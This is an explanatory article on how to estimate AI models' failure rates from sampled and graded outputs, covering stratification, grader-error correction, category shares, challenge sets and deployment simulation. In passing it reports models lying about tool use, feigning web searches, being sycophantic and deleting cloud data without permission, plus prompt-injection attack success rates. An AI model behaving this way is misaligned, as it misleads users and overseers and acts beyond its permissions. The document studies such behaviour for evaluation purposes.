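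*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies the same approach for randomized trials in which people would otherwise have to score every essay. It shows that the best categories for a corrected estimate group essays on which the grader makes similar errors, even if their true scores vary widely. For example, if a grader always gives long essays one point too many, separating long essays from short ones removes that source of variance. The optimal sample sizes follow Neyman's rule, with the standard deviation of the grader's errors replacing that of the outcomes. In the paper's simulations, stratification consistently improved precision when the size or direction of the errors differed systematically between groups.

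### How much the corrections gain in practice

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of these steps adds. They used three datasets of human preferences between model responses and a fourth of human judgments about whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Because every item already had a human label, they could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them using each sampling method, and compare the estimates with the true averages.

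Most of the gain came from stratification, which involved dividing the outputs into ten bands by automatic score, sampling proportionally and weighting the human results. Without the bands, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 7% to 62% higher for the preference data and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 question-answering systems.

After stratification, even the best possible linear correction with fixed factors reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, and an evaluator would need all the human labels to calculate it. When Liu and colleagues estimated a separate factor for each band from the sampled labels, the error on the preference data rose by 3% to 9% because each band had too few labels. Without bands, the same kind of correction had reduced the error by 5% to 38%. A large reported gain from prediction-powered inference over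 simple random sampling may therefore be one that stratification alone would have provided.

Unequal sample sizes had larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues used the automatic scores to predict which bands would vary most and drew more outputs from those. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, and the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For one of the systems that got worse, the automatic grader rated the answers in the top band as almost certain to have good support, so the method cut that band's sample from 25 to 5. People agreed with the grader on only 77% of those answers, so the band still varied a great deal, and five labels were too few to estimate its rate of good support.

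Unequal sampling may be more worthwhile when failures are rare, because proportional samples contain few of them. Yi Liu reports that YouTube's method more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed the interval by over 30%, which means the variance fell by about half. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have no evidence about where failures occur start with proportional sampling from score bands and a weighted average of the human labels.

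A small pilot sample could provide that evidence, but most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that earlier labels don't affect which outputs the evaluator labels next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If they do, a band whose pilot labels happen to be all the same may get few further labels, and the unrepresentative pilot then dominates that band's average. Liu and colleagues got the best results for the question-answering systems by averaging the sample sizes suggested by the pilot with those suggested by the automatic scores. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with using the scores alone, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

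## Where category shares come from and how labelling errors matter

Reweighting requires category shares. The invented example supplied them, but a real evaluator has to measure them, usually by using a language model to sort outputs into topics. This takes fewer resources than grading, but both the classifier and the grader make mistakes.

### Classifying a large sample first

A developer can run the classifier over a whole month of logs and count the labels. If that costs too much, the developer can use *two-phase sampling* instead.

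1. Draw a large simple random sample of $n'$ outputs and classify each one. If $n'_k$ of them fall in category $k$, the estimated share is $n'_k/n'$.
2. Within each category, draw a smaller random subsample of $n_k$ outputs and grade those.
3. Put the estimated shares and failure rates into the stratified estimator.

Lohr, in *Two-phase sampling*, recommends the design when the variable of interest is expensive to measure and a related one is cheap. The European Union's land survey works this way, according to the textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling*. Surveyors first classify the land at every node of a 2 km grid, then select a stratified subsample.

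The chapter also gives an approximate variance. It is the stratified estimator's variance plus an extra term for the uncertainty in the shares:

$$\frac{1}{n'}\sum_k W_k\,(p_k - P)^2$$

This term is zero when all categories fail equally often, because the shares then make no difference to $P$.

The extra term is usually small. If an evaluator has the equal-size sample of 1,600 graded replies and estimates the shares from only 2,000 other random replies, the standard error of $P$ rises from 0.324 to 0.326 percentage points. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (Ekman, 2026) likewise treats the first phase's contribution as negligible when its sample is much larger than the second phase's.

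Finding enough rare replies requires classifying far more than 2,000. A sample of 2,000 contains about two weapons replies, so the 95% interval for that category's share is 0.01% to 0.36%. Finding 400 weapons replies takes about 400,000 random replies, which the classifier labels so that graders don't have to.

Ekman also uses the first phase to create the categories. He simulates many short stretches of a program on a baseline processor, groups those that behave alike, and tests new processor designs on one stretch from each group. His largest error for any program was 3%, while the industry's usual method, using 20 stretches, was off by 40–60% for two programs. An evaluator could similarly group prompts by how the previous version of a model handled them, then test the new version on a few prompts from each group.

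Two-phase sampling can also correct for missing grades. Lohr notes that a subsample of the nonrespondents can serve as the second phase. If 200 of the 400 everyday replies are still ungraded at the deadline, the evaluator can pick 50 of them at random, make sure graders finish those, and give each one a weight of four.

### When the classifier picks the wrong category

Suppose the classifier labels 1% of everyday requests as weapons requests and makes no other mistakes. That adds 9,000 replies to a weapons category that should have 1,000, making it ten times its true size.

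| Category | Share according to the classifier | Failure rate in the classifier's category | Failure rate in the true category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 89.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| B: health | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| C: legal and financial advice | 1.9% | 10% | 10% |
| D: weapons | 1.0% | 4.45% | 40% |
| **Shares × rates** | | **0.84%** | **1.20%** |

If the evaluator samples and grades within the classifier's own categories, the weighted average equals $P$ even when the classifier puts some outputs in the wrong category. But the comparison between categories is badly wrong. Outputs in the weapons category seem to fail less than half as often as those in legal and financial advice, when they really fail four times as often.

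The estimate of $P$ is biased if the failure rates and the category shares come from different sources. An evaluator might measure failure rates on a benchmark with hand-sorted prompts, then take the shares from the classifier. The estimate is then 1.2%, because the 9,000 misplaced everyday replies count as if they failed 40% of the time. In general, moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of category A into category D changes this estimate by $\varepsilon\,W_A\,(p_D - p_A)$.

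Mistakes in the other direction affect the estimate much less here. If the classifier sent half of all weapons replies to the everyday category, the mixed estimate would fall only from 0.84% to 0.82%. So an evaluator who combines sources should check the classifier's *precision* on rare categories before its recall. An evaluator who read 200 of the replies labelled as weapons would find that only about 20 belong in that category.

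Graders can also record each reply's true category. Of 400 replies from the classifier's weapons category, roughly 40 would actually be about weapons, and 16 of those would fail. That recovers the 40% failure rate, but with a margin of error of 15 points instead of 5.

Published classifiers vary a lot in how well they agree with hand labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use had a kappa of 0.82, while the one for the user's intent had a kappa of only 0.55. When the intent classifier labeled a conversation as "Expressing" (sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action), it was right 35% of the time. Multiplying that label's share by a failure rate measured on truly expressive conversations would be a mistake of the kind shown in the table.

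### Correcting for the grader's errors

Let $r$ be the grader's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The failure rate that the grader reports, $P_g$, combines the failures it catches with the passing outputs it wrongly flags:

$$P_g = r\,P + f\,(1-P)$$

Solving for $P$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

$$\hat P = \frac{P_g - f}{r - f}$$

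For rare failures, the false positive rate $f$ matters most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. With 90% recall, the grader would report a prevalence of 0.19%. Low recall can at worst cause the grader to miss every failure, whereas false positives can outnumber true positives many times over.

Suppose the grader for the invented product has 90% recall ($r$) and a 1% false positive rate ($f$). It reports an overall failure rate of 1.75%, about twice the true 0.84%. Everyday requests appear to fail 1.4% of the time instead of 0.5%, and weapons requests 36.6% instead of 40%. When $r$ and $f$ are the same in every category, the measured difference between any two rates is the true difference multiplied by $r-f$, here 0.89. Grader error distorts ratios more, making weapons requests appear to fail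 25 times as often as everyday ones instead of 80 times.

The two kinds of mistake cancel when the failure rate is $f/(1-r+f)$. For this grader that is about 9%, so its figure for legal and financial advice is almost right (9.9% instead of 10%). *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which biased the rate by only 4 points. The paper points out that this cancellation doesn't make the judge reliable on individual items. The errors would also stop cancelling if prevalence changed a lot.

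The correction requires estimates of $r$ and $f$ from outputs that people have labeled too, and their uncertainty carries over. Dobi and colleagues give the variance as approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(P_g) + \hat P^2\,\text{Var}(\hat r) + (1-\hat P)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat f)}{(r-f)^2}$$

If people check the grader on 1,000 passing outputs, the uncertainty in $f$ alone gives $\hat P$ a standard error of 0.35 points, more than the 0.32 points of sampling error in the equal-size sample. The uncertainty in recall, checked on 200 failing outputs, adds only about 0.02 points. Pinterest therefore spends its validation budget mainly on content that doesn't violate the policy.

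*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the estimator to language-model judges, with a confidence interval and a method for deciding how many failing and passing outputs to check. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when $f$ exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The invented grader's $f$ is above that threshold, so its rate would need correcting.

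The formula also works for category shares. In the misclassification example, the classifier wrongly puts 0.9% of non-weapons replies in the weapons category and misses no real weapons replies. With $r = 1$ and $f = 0.9\%$, the formula corrects a measured share of 1% to the true 0.1%.

### When the correction fails

The estimate is negative whenever the grader's reported rate is below $f$, which happens easily when $f$ is estimated from few labels. For one catalog in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three hand-labeled titles came from outside the catalog, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

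*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers are similar. It corrects the measured rates for the classifier's errors and sets negative estimates to zero. In a check on 164 pairs, the classifier wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero. A measured rate of 5% becomes 2.2%, but three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. The study's intervals include this uncertainty because each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds redraws the papers and also draws new values for the classifier's accuracy.

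A poor grader makes the estimate unstable, because the correction divides by $r-f$, the grader's recall minus its false positive rate. If recall is 30% and the false positive rate is 20%, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

A grader that flags nothing is worse still. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case for a judge monitoring agents that carry out transactions, and concludes that no correction can recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing. If the judge's recall really were 20%, zero flags in 1,000 outputs would put prevalence below about 1.5%, but a judge may be completely unable to recognize a particular kind of failure. The paper also warns that its corrected rates (29% to 56% when the judge reports 10%) are only rough, because its recall figure is for patterns of failure while the judge flags single turns.

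$r$ and $f$ must be the same in the validation data as in the data being corrected. An evaluator who reuses one validation set for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. PPI++ avoids that assumption but needs human labels for each model. The error rates may also differ between common and rare topics, or between popular and obscure content. Pinterest draws its validation items with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and weights them the same way, so $r$ and $f$ describe the whole population even if the judge is worse on some of it.

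### Users, conversations, messages or views

Category shares depend on what the evaluator counts. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, a study of how people use Claude, found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the median session for the same output has a single human prompt. Blog writing in chat therefore makes up a much larger share of messages than of conversations. Counting tokens, the units of text that a model processes, would change the shares again, because conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many.

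The shares and the failure rates must use the same unit. Suppose conversations about legal and financial advice in the invented product average 15 replies and all others average five. Legal and financial advice is then 1.9% of replies but only 0.64% of conversations. Combining shares of conversations with failure rates per reply would give an overall failure rate of 0.72% instead of 0.84%, which is not the correct rate for either replies or conversations.

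The best unit depends on the question. Liu notes that YouTube's prevalence can be measured per upload, which counts every video equally, or per view. Dobi and colleagues also suggest measuring *user reach*, the fraction of a day's users who saw at least one violation, which can be far higher than the rate per item. A user who gets 50 replies a month, each with a 0.84% chance of failing, has a 34% chance of seeing at least one failure if failures are independent. If failures cluster in a few users' conversations, most users' chance is lower.

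### Shares that change over time

In the invented product, if the shares of the two rarest categories double and the share of everyday requests shrinks to make room, the failure rate $P$ rises from 0.84% to 1.06%. This is an increase of about a quarter, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Real shares can move by more than that. Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If half of the invented product's legal and financial replies were about tax, and those replies became eight times as common for a day, $P$ would be about 1.5% that day. Anthropic now samples continuously. Its earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, which averages over the weekly cycle but can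 easily miss a seasonal peak.

Slower changes in category shares also affect $P$. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. If a model invented facts in 4% of its replies to information requests and 1% of its replies to writing requests, that shift alone would raise the two topics' combined contribution to $P$ from 0.92 to 1.20 percentage points. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gradually used the chatbot for more sensitive topics, such as health and mental health, so shares from a product's early months may understate the categories that worry evaluators most.

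Tasks can also move out of the population being sampled. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, coding kept moving from Claude.ai to automated workflows in its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026.

An evaluator can apply last month's category shares to this month's failure rates to find out whether a change in $P$ comes from the model or from the mix of categories. Grading more outputs won't show which it is. Dobi and colleagues say that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, day-to-day movement comes less from sampling error than from labeling decisions and shifts in topics.

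### Estimating prevalence without the logs

Outside evaluators usually have no access to a product's traffic. They can still report each category's failure rate, which doesn't depend on the shares. That is often the best choice, and it lets anyone who knows the shares calculate $P$.

Researchers can also apply a published usage mix and name it. The most detailed one for ChatGPT is probably OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which gives the topics of a sample of messages. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the data under a license that allows reuse with attribution. For Claude, there are Anthropic's January 2026 report and the March and June reports that followed it. PPC Land, a news site, gives the size and dates of the March sample.

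| Published mix | What it counts | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Signals | Messages | July 2024 to September 2026 | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, without enterprise accounts or Codex |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Conversations and API transcripts | November 2025 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 million conversations | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API |
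| Anthropic, June 2026 | Conversations, sampled every day | Spring 2026, with monthly data | Chat and Cowork, with the API separate |

OpenAI warns that its published breakdown of usage by topic probably underrepresents business and technical use. A bigger problem for safety evaluators is that such breakdowns use topics like writing and technical help rather than weapons or defamation. An evaluator who plans to use one should measure failure rates by the same topics, because the published shares won't fit different categories.

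Two datasets can also give different category shares for the same product. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Signals with Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Writing was 38% of work-related conversations in the WildChat sample and 40% in Signals, but topics differed much more outside work. Practical guidance, for example, was 8% of non-work conversations in the WildChat sample, far below its share in Signals.

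Applying a named mix is a form of standardization, and the mix doesn't have to come from traffic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite benchmark questions in the style of different people, then dropped rewrites that had lost necessary information. This left each persona with a different set of questions, and some sets were easier than others. The researchers therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and weighted the results to match the original benchmark's mix. Their figures describe that mix and don't measure how often people write in each style.

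If no published mix fits, the evaluator can give a range for $P$. Without any limits on the shares, the range runs from the lowest category rate to the highest (0.5% to 40%), but even loose limits narrow it greatly. To find the highest possible $P$, the evaluator gives every category its minimum share, then assigns the remainder to the categories with the highest failure rates first, up to their maximums. To find the lowest, the evaluator assigns the remainder to the categories with the lowest rates first.

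| Category | Failure rate | Plausible share | Shares giving the lowest P | Shares giving the highest P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 0.5% | 80–95% | 95% | 81.5% |
| B: health | 2% | 3–12% | 3.95% | 12% |
| C: legal and financial advice | 10% | 1–6% | 1% | 6% |
| D: weapons | 40% | 0.05–0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| **Overall failure rate (P)** | | | **0.67%** | **1.45%** |

This range holds only if the failure rates are exact. The interval for everyday requests is wide (0.1% to 1.8%), and accounting for it widens the range for $P$ to roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. Grading more everyday replies would therefore narrow the range more than learning the exact category shares would.

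## When the prompts in a category were chosen to be hard

Every estimate of $P$ so far has used failure rates from random samples of each category. Many safety tests instead use a *challenge set*, prompts that evaluators chose because models are likely to fail on them. Reweighting by category share can't correct for that selection.

Suppose one in ten requests for legal and financial advice in the invented product is hard, perhaps because the user has left out an important fact. The model fails on 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the others, so its failure rate for the whole category is 10%. An evaluator who takes all 400 replies in this category from hard requests will find about 220 failures, or 55%. Because the category's share is 1.9%, using 55% instead of 10% raises the estimate of $P$ from 0.84% to 1.7%, even though every category's share is correct and the samples from the other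 three categories are random.

### Why no category share repairs the rate

With $\pi_i$ again as output $i$'s chance of selection and $y_i$ as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the failure rate that the evaluator should expect to find in category $k$ is approximately

$$p_k + \frac{\text{Cov}_k(\pi, y)}{\bar\pi_k}$$

where the covariance is over the outputs in the category and $\bar\pi_k$ is their average chance of selection. The second term is the bias, which is 45 points in the example. It is zero when selection has nothing to do with failure, and positive when the evaluator favors prompts that make the model fail. The category share doesn't appear in it. The evaluator could still reach the right total by pretending that the share is 0.35% instead of 1.9%, but calculating that false share requires the true failure rate.

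If the evaluator knows each request's selection probability, they can still estimate prevalence by weighting each request by the inverse of that probability. Suppose a sample has 300 hard requests and 100 others. It should contain about 165 failures among the hard requests and 5 among the others, a raw failure rate of 42.5%. Each hard request represents about 6.3 requests in the month's traffic and each of the others represents 171, so the weighted failures add up to 1,900 out of 19,000, which is the correct 10%. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a random sample of 400, but the evaluator gets about 170 failures to study instead of 40.

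Usually nobody knows these selection probabilities. Someone who invents a prompt isn't drawing it from a population, and users who report bad answers don't report a known fraction of them. Even a known sampling design isn't enough if ordinary requests had no chance of selection, as with the non-English replies in the earlier example.

Developers often build challenge sets from conversations in which an earlier model failed. If the old model failed on a fraction $P_{\text{old}}$ of all turns, the new model's overall failure rate is

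$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}}\,a + (1-P_{\text{old}})\,b$$

where $a$ is its failure rate on the turns that the old model got wrong and $b$ is its failure rate on all the others. The challenge set measures only $a$. Suppose the old model failed on 0.1% of turns and the new one fails on just 20% of those. If $b$ is 0.2%, the new model fails more than twice as often as the old one overall, although it has fixed four fifths of the old failures.

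### Two failure rates for harassment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in April, contains both kinds of figure. For its "Production Benchmarks", OpenAI collected difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well. GPT-5.5 passed 82.2% of the harassment conversations and failed 17.8%. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. It estimated from these replies that about 0.056% of conversation turns would violate the harassment policy.

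The 17.8% is about 300 times the 0.056%, but the two figures have different denominators. The first is a fraction of difficult conversations in one category. The second is a fraction of *all* turns, most of which probably have nothing to do with harassment, so it corresponds to $W_k p_k$, a category's share times its failure rate, rather than to $p_k$ alone. If 1% of turns carried some risk of harassment and produced all the violations, the failure rate among them would be 5.6%. If only 0.2% of turns did, it would be 28%, which is higher than on the benchmark.

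The ratio limits how common the hard cases can be, but it isn't an error factor, because the two figures estimate different quantities. If conversations like those in the benchmark made up a fraction $h$ of all turns, they alone would produce violations in 17.8% × $h$ of turns. That can't exceed the overall violation rate of 0.056%, so $h$ is at most about 0.3%, or one turn in 318, provided that both estimates are accurate and use the same standard.

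OpenAI warns that error rates on the benchmark don't represent average traffic, and that its traffic estimates are experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Both figures are for the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower error rate in the finished product because it has other safeguards. Hard prompts can also be difficult to grade. The pass rate for hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow.

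There is also no constant ratio for converting one kind of figure into the other. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, reports both kinds for GPT-5.4. The table below shows ratios calculated from its figures.

| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
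|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |

Ranking the categories by failure rate on the challenge set would put graphic violence well ahead of sexual content, but violations involving sexual content were eight times as common in real use. The ratio between the challenge-set rate and the rate in real use also changes over time. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging harassment prompts fell from 24.1% to 21.0%, while the rate in real use rose from 32.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 turns. Part of that increase may be due to changes in what users asked, which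 a fixed set of prompts can't reflect.

### Which later cards have both figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) keeps both. It forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would violate the harassment policy. The GPT-5.5 card's figure was 56 per 100,000, but the difference doesn't show that harassment fell by 85%, because OpenAI had changed its measurement process. The change was so large that OpenAI considers the GPT-5.5 card's estimates impossible to check fairly against later data. When it applied the new process to both models, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content on average.

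That comparison found a statistically significant increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the increase could be due to chance. The card's challenge table merges hate and harassment into one category, which makes it harder to track either one across cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still uses the challenging prompts, but its section on model safety doesn't estimate how often disallowed content would occur in representative traffic. OpenAI did estimate how often Astra would misbehave on its own employees' coding tasks. Among 54,218 tasks, an automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Those rates don't apply to ordinary ChatGPT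 conversations, and OpenAI treats them mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call the method behind the traffic estimates *deployment simulation*. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model and cut each conversation off after that message. A candidate model then writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for each kind of misbehavior. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the sample needs no weights. The estimate combines the candidate model's failure rates with the existing model's mix of requests, so it is a good forecast only if people keep asking for roughly the same things.

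The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. After each release, they could check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

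They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's challenge sets in nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenge sets predicted it in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and the challenge sets in 16.

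Three of the challenge sets' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the set predicted no change. That is a real weakness, because extremist outputs became over five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenge sets in 7. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, but an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. The simulation's advantage is plausible, but 13 cases are too few to measure it well.

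The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including some that aren't disallowed content, such as lying about the use of tools. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It forecast 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 turns, when the true figure was 207 and the previous rate was 65. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127, when the true figure was 322 and the previous rate was 268.

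Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split is less informative than it looks, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in any category that changed that much. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change, so they can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation's forecast.

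The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. According to the researchers, a perfect reconstruction of the product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. So even a representative sample of prompts can give a wrong rate if the model runs under unrealistic conditions.

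The study also used challenge-set results to estimate rates of real misbehavior. For each category, it fitted a line relating the logarithm of the real failure rate to the logarithm of the challenge-set failure rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used the line to predict the real rate for GPT-5.4. For harassment, the prediction was 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the true 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, it was 0.7 when the true rate was 11.4. A developer can calibrate a challenge set this way without knowing how its prompts were chosen, but needs real failure rates for several earlier models, and a line fitted to only three points is imprecise.

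The simulation had a better average score than these calibrated predictions (p = 0.047). The researchers advise against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenge-set predictions after seeing the real rates. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

OpenAI was testing its own method on logs that outsiders can't inspect. The same graders labeled both the simulated and the real replies, so a mistake that affects both equally would cancel out and leave the forecast looking accurate. However, the researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and published the unfavorable results.

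### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators could replay conversations from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Using the WildChat estimates to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

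WildChat's selection probabilities are also unknown, since nobody knows how the volunteers differ from other users. But nobody chose the conversations for their difficulty, and the estimates have the right denominator, so they can be roughly correct without weights. Their accuracy depends on the behavior being measured. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe a version of the test with five models. In six categories that they associate with *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so a model had few opportunities to misreport what it did with its tools.

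OpenAI staff also ran these tests, and could measure the errors only because they had the private data. An outside evaluator who applies the method to another company's model can't check the errors this way. WildChat contains conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it predicts the behavior of other companies' models equally well.

### What challenge sets do better

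Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its study, puts the limit of the experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. If an evaluator can find prompts on which the model fails one time in ten, 30 of them are enough for a 95% chance. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to such targeted tests.

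Challenge sets also reduce the number of outputs an evaluator has to grade to compare models. Suppose harassment appears in 0.056% of one model's turns and half that share of another's. An evaluator would have to grade about 84,000 random turns from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a challenge set where the first model fails 17.8% of the time, about 225 prompts per model would be enough to detect a halving. The smaller test shows only that the second model handles those prompts better, and harassment in real use can move in the opposite direction, as the figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 show.

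OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its older tests had become relatively saturated: its models passed nearly everything, so the tests could hardly measure further progress. The harder prompts leave room for improvement. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the pass rate for requests about violent crime rose from 90.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Challenge sets eventually saturate too. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every prompt in the extremism set, but GPT-5.5 then passed only 92.5%, so a saturated test may still be worth keeping to detect regressions.

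For some risks, the average over ordinary traffic isn't the relevant quantity, because an attacker looks for prompts that work and tries again after a failure. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

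There is less reason to use hard prompts when a single failure does little damage. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi cares less about whether a user can trick a model into hateful statements than about how rare such statements are in practice. That seems right for hateful text, but it would be a poor argument about help with a biological weapon, where even one success could be a catastrophe.

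### Stress tests built from old mistakes

Anthropic's work on sycophancy used a random sample to estimate how common it was and a challenge set to test whether newer models had improved. In the random sample, the rate of sycophancy was 9% for all guidance conversations and 25% for those about relationships. The challenge set consisted of guidance conversations that users had shared through Anthropic's feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic gave each new model part of such a conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, then graded what it wrote next. Because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, this setup makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

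The stress test that showed that improvement contains only conversations that a user chose to share and an earlier model handled badly, and nobody knows the probability of either. The improvement therefore can't be applied to the 25% to estimate the new model's rate in ordinary use. If it did carry over, the 25% would fall to 12.5%, and the overall rate would fall from 9% to about 7.5%, because relationships are 12% of guidance conversations. The new model's actual rate could be higher or lower than 12.5%, and Anthropic would need a new random sample to find out.

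Even the comparison between the two models may favor the newer one. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test contains more of that model's weak points than a neutral test would, and none that only its successor has. OpenAI makes this point about a test in the Astra card that uses attacks designed to get past earlier GPT models' safeguards. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected.

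Chance adds to the problem if the evaluator compares a new model's replies with the old model's original ones. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of replies to one kind of request. If an evaluator collects the prompts that led to those failures and runs the *same* model on them again, it will fail about 1% of the time instead of 100%. The evaluator has to generate new replies from both models to avoid mistaking this drop for progress.

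### Oversampling likely failures and correcting for it

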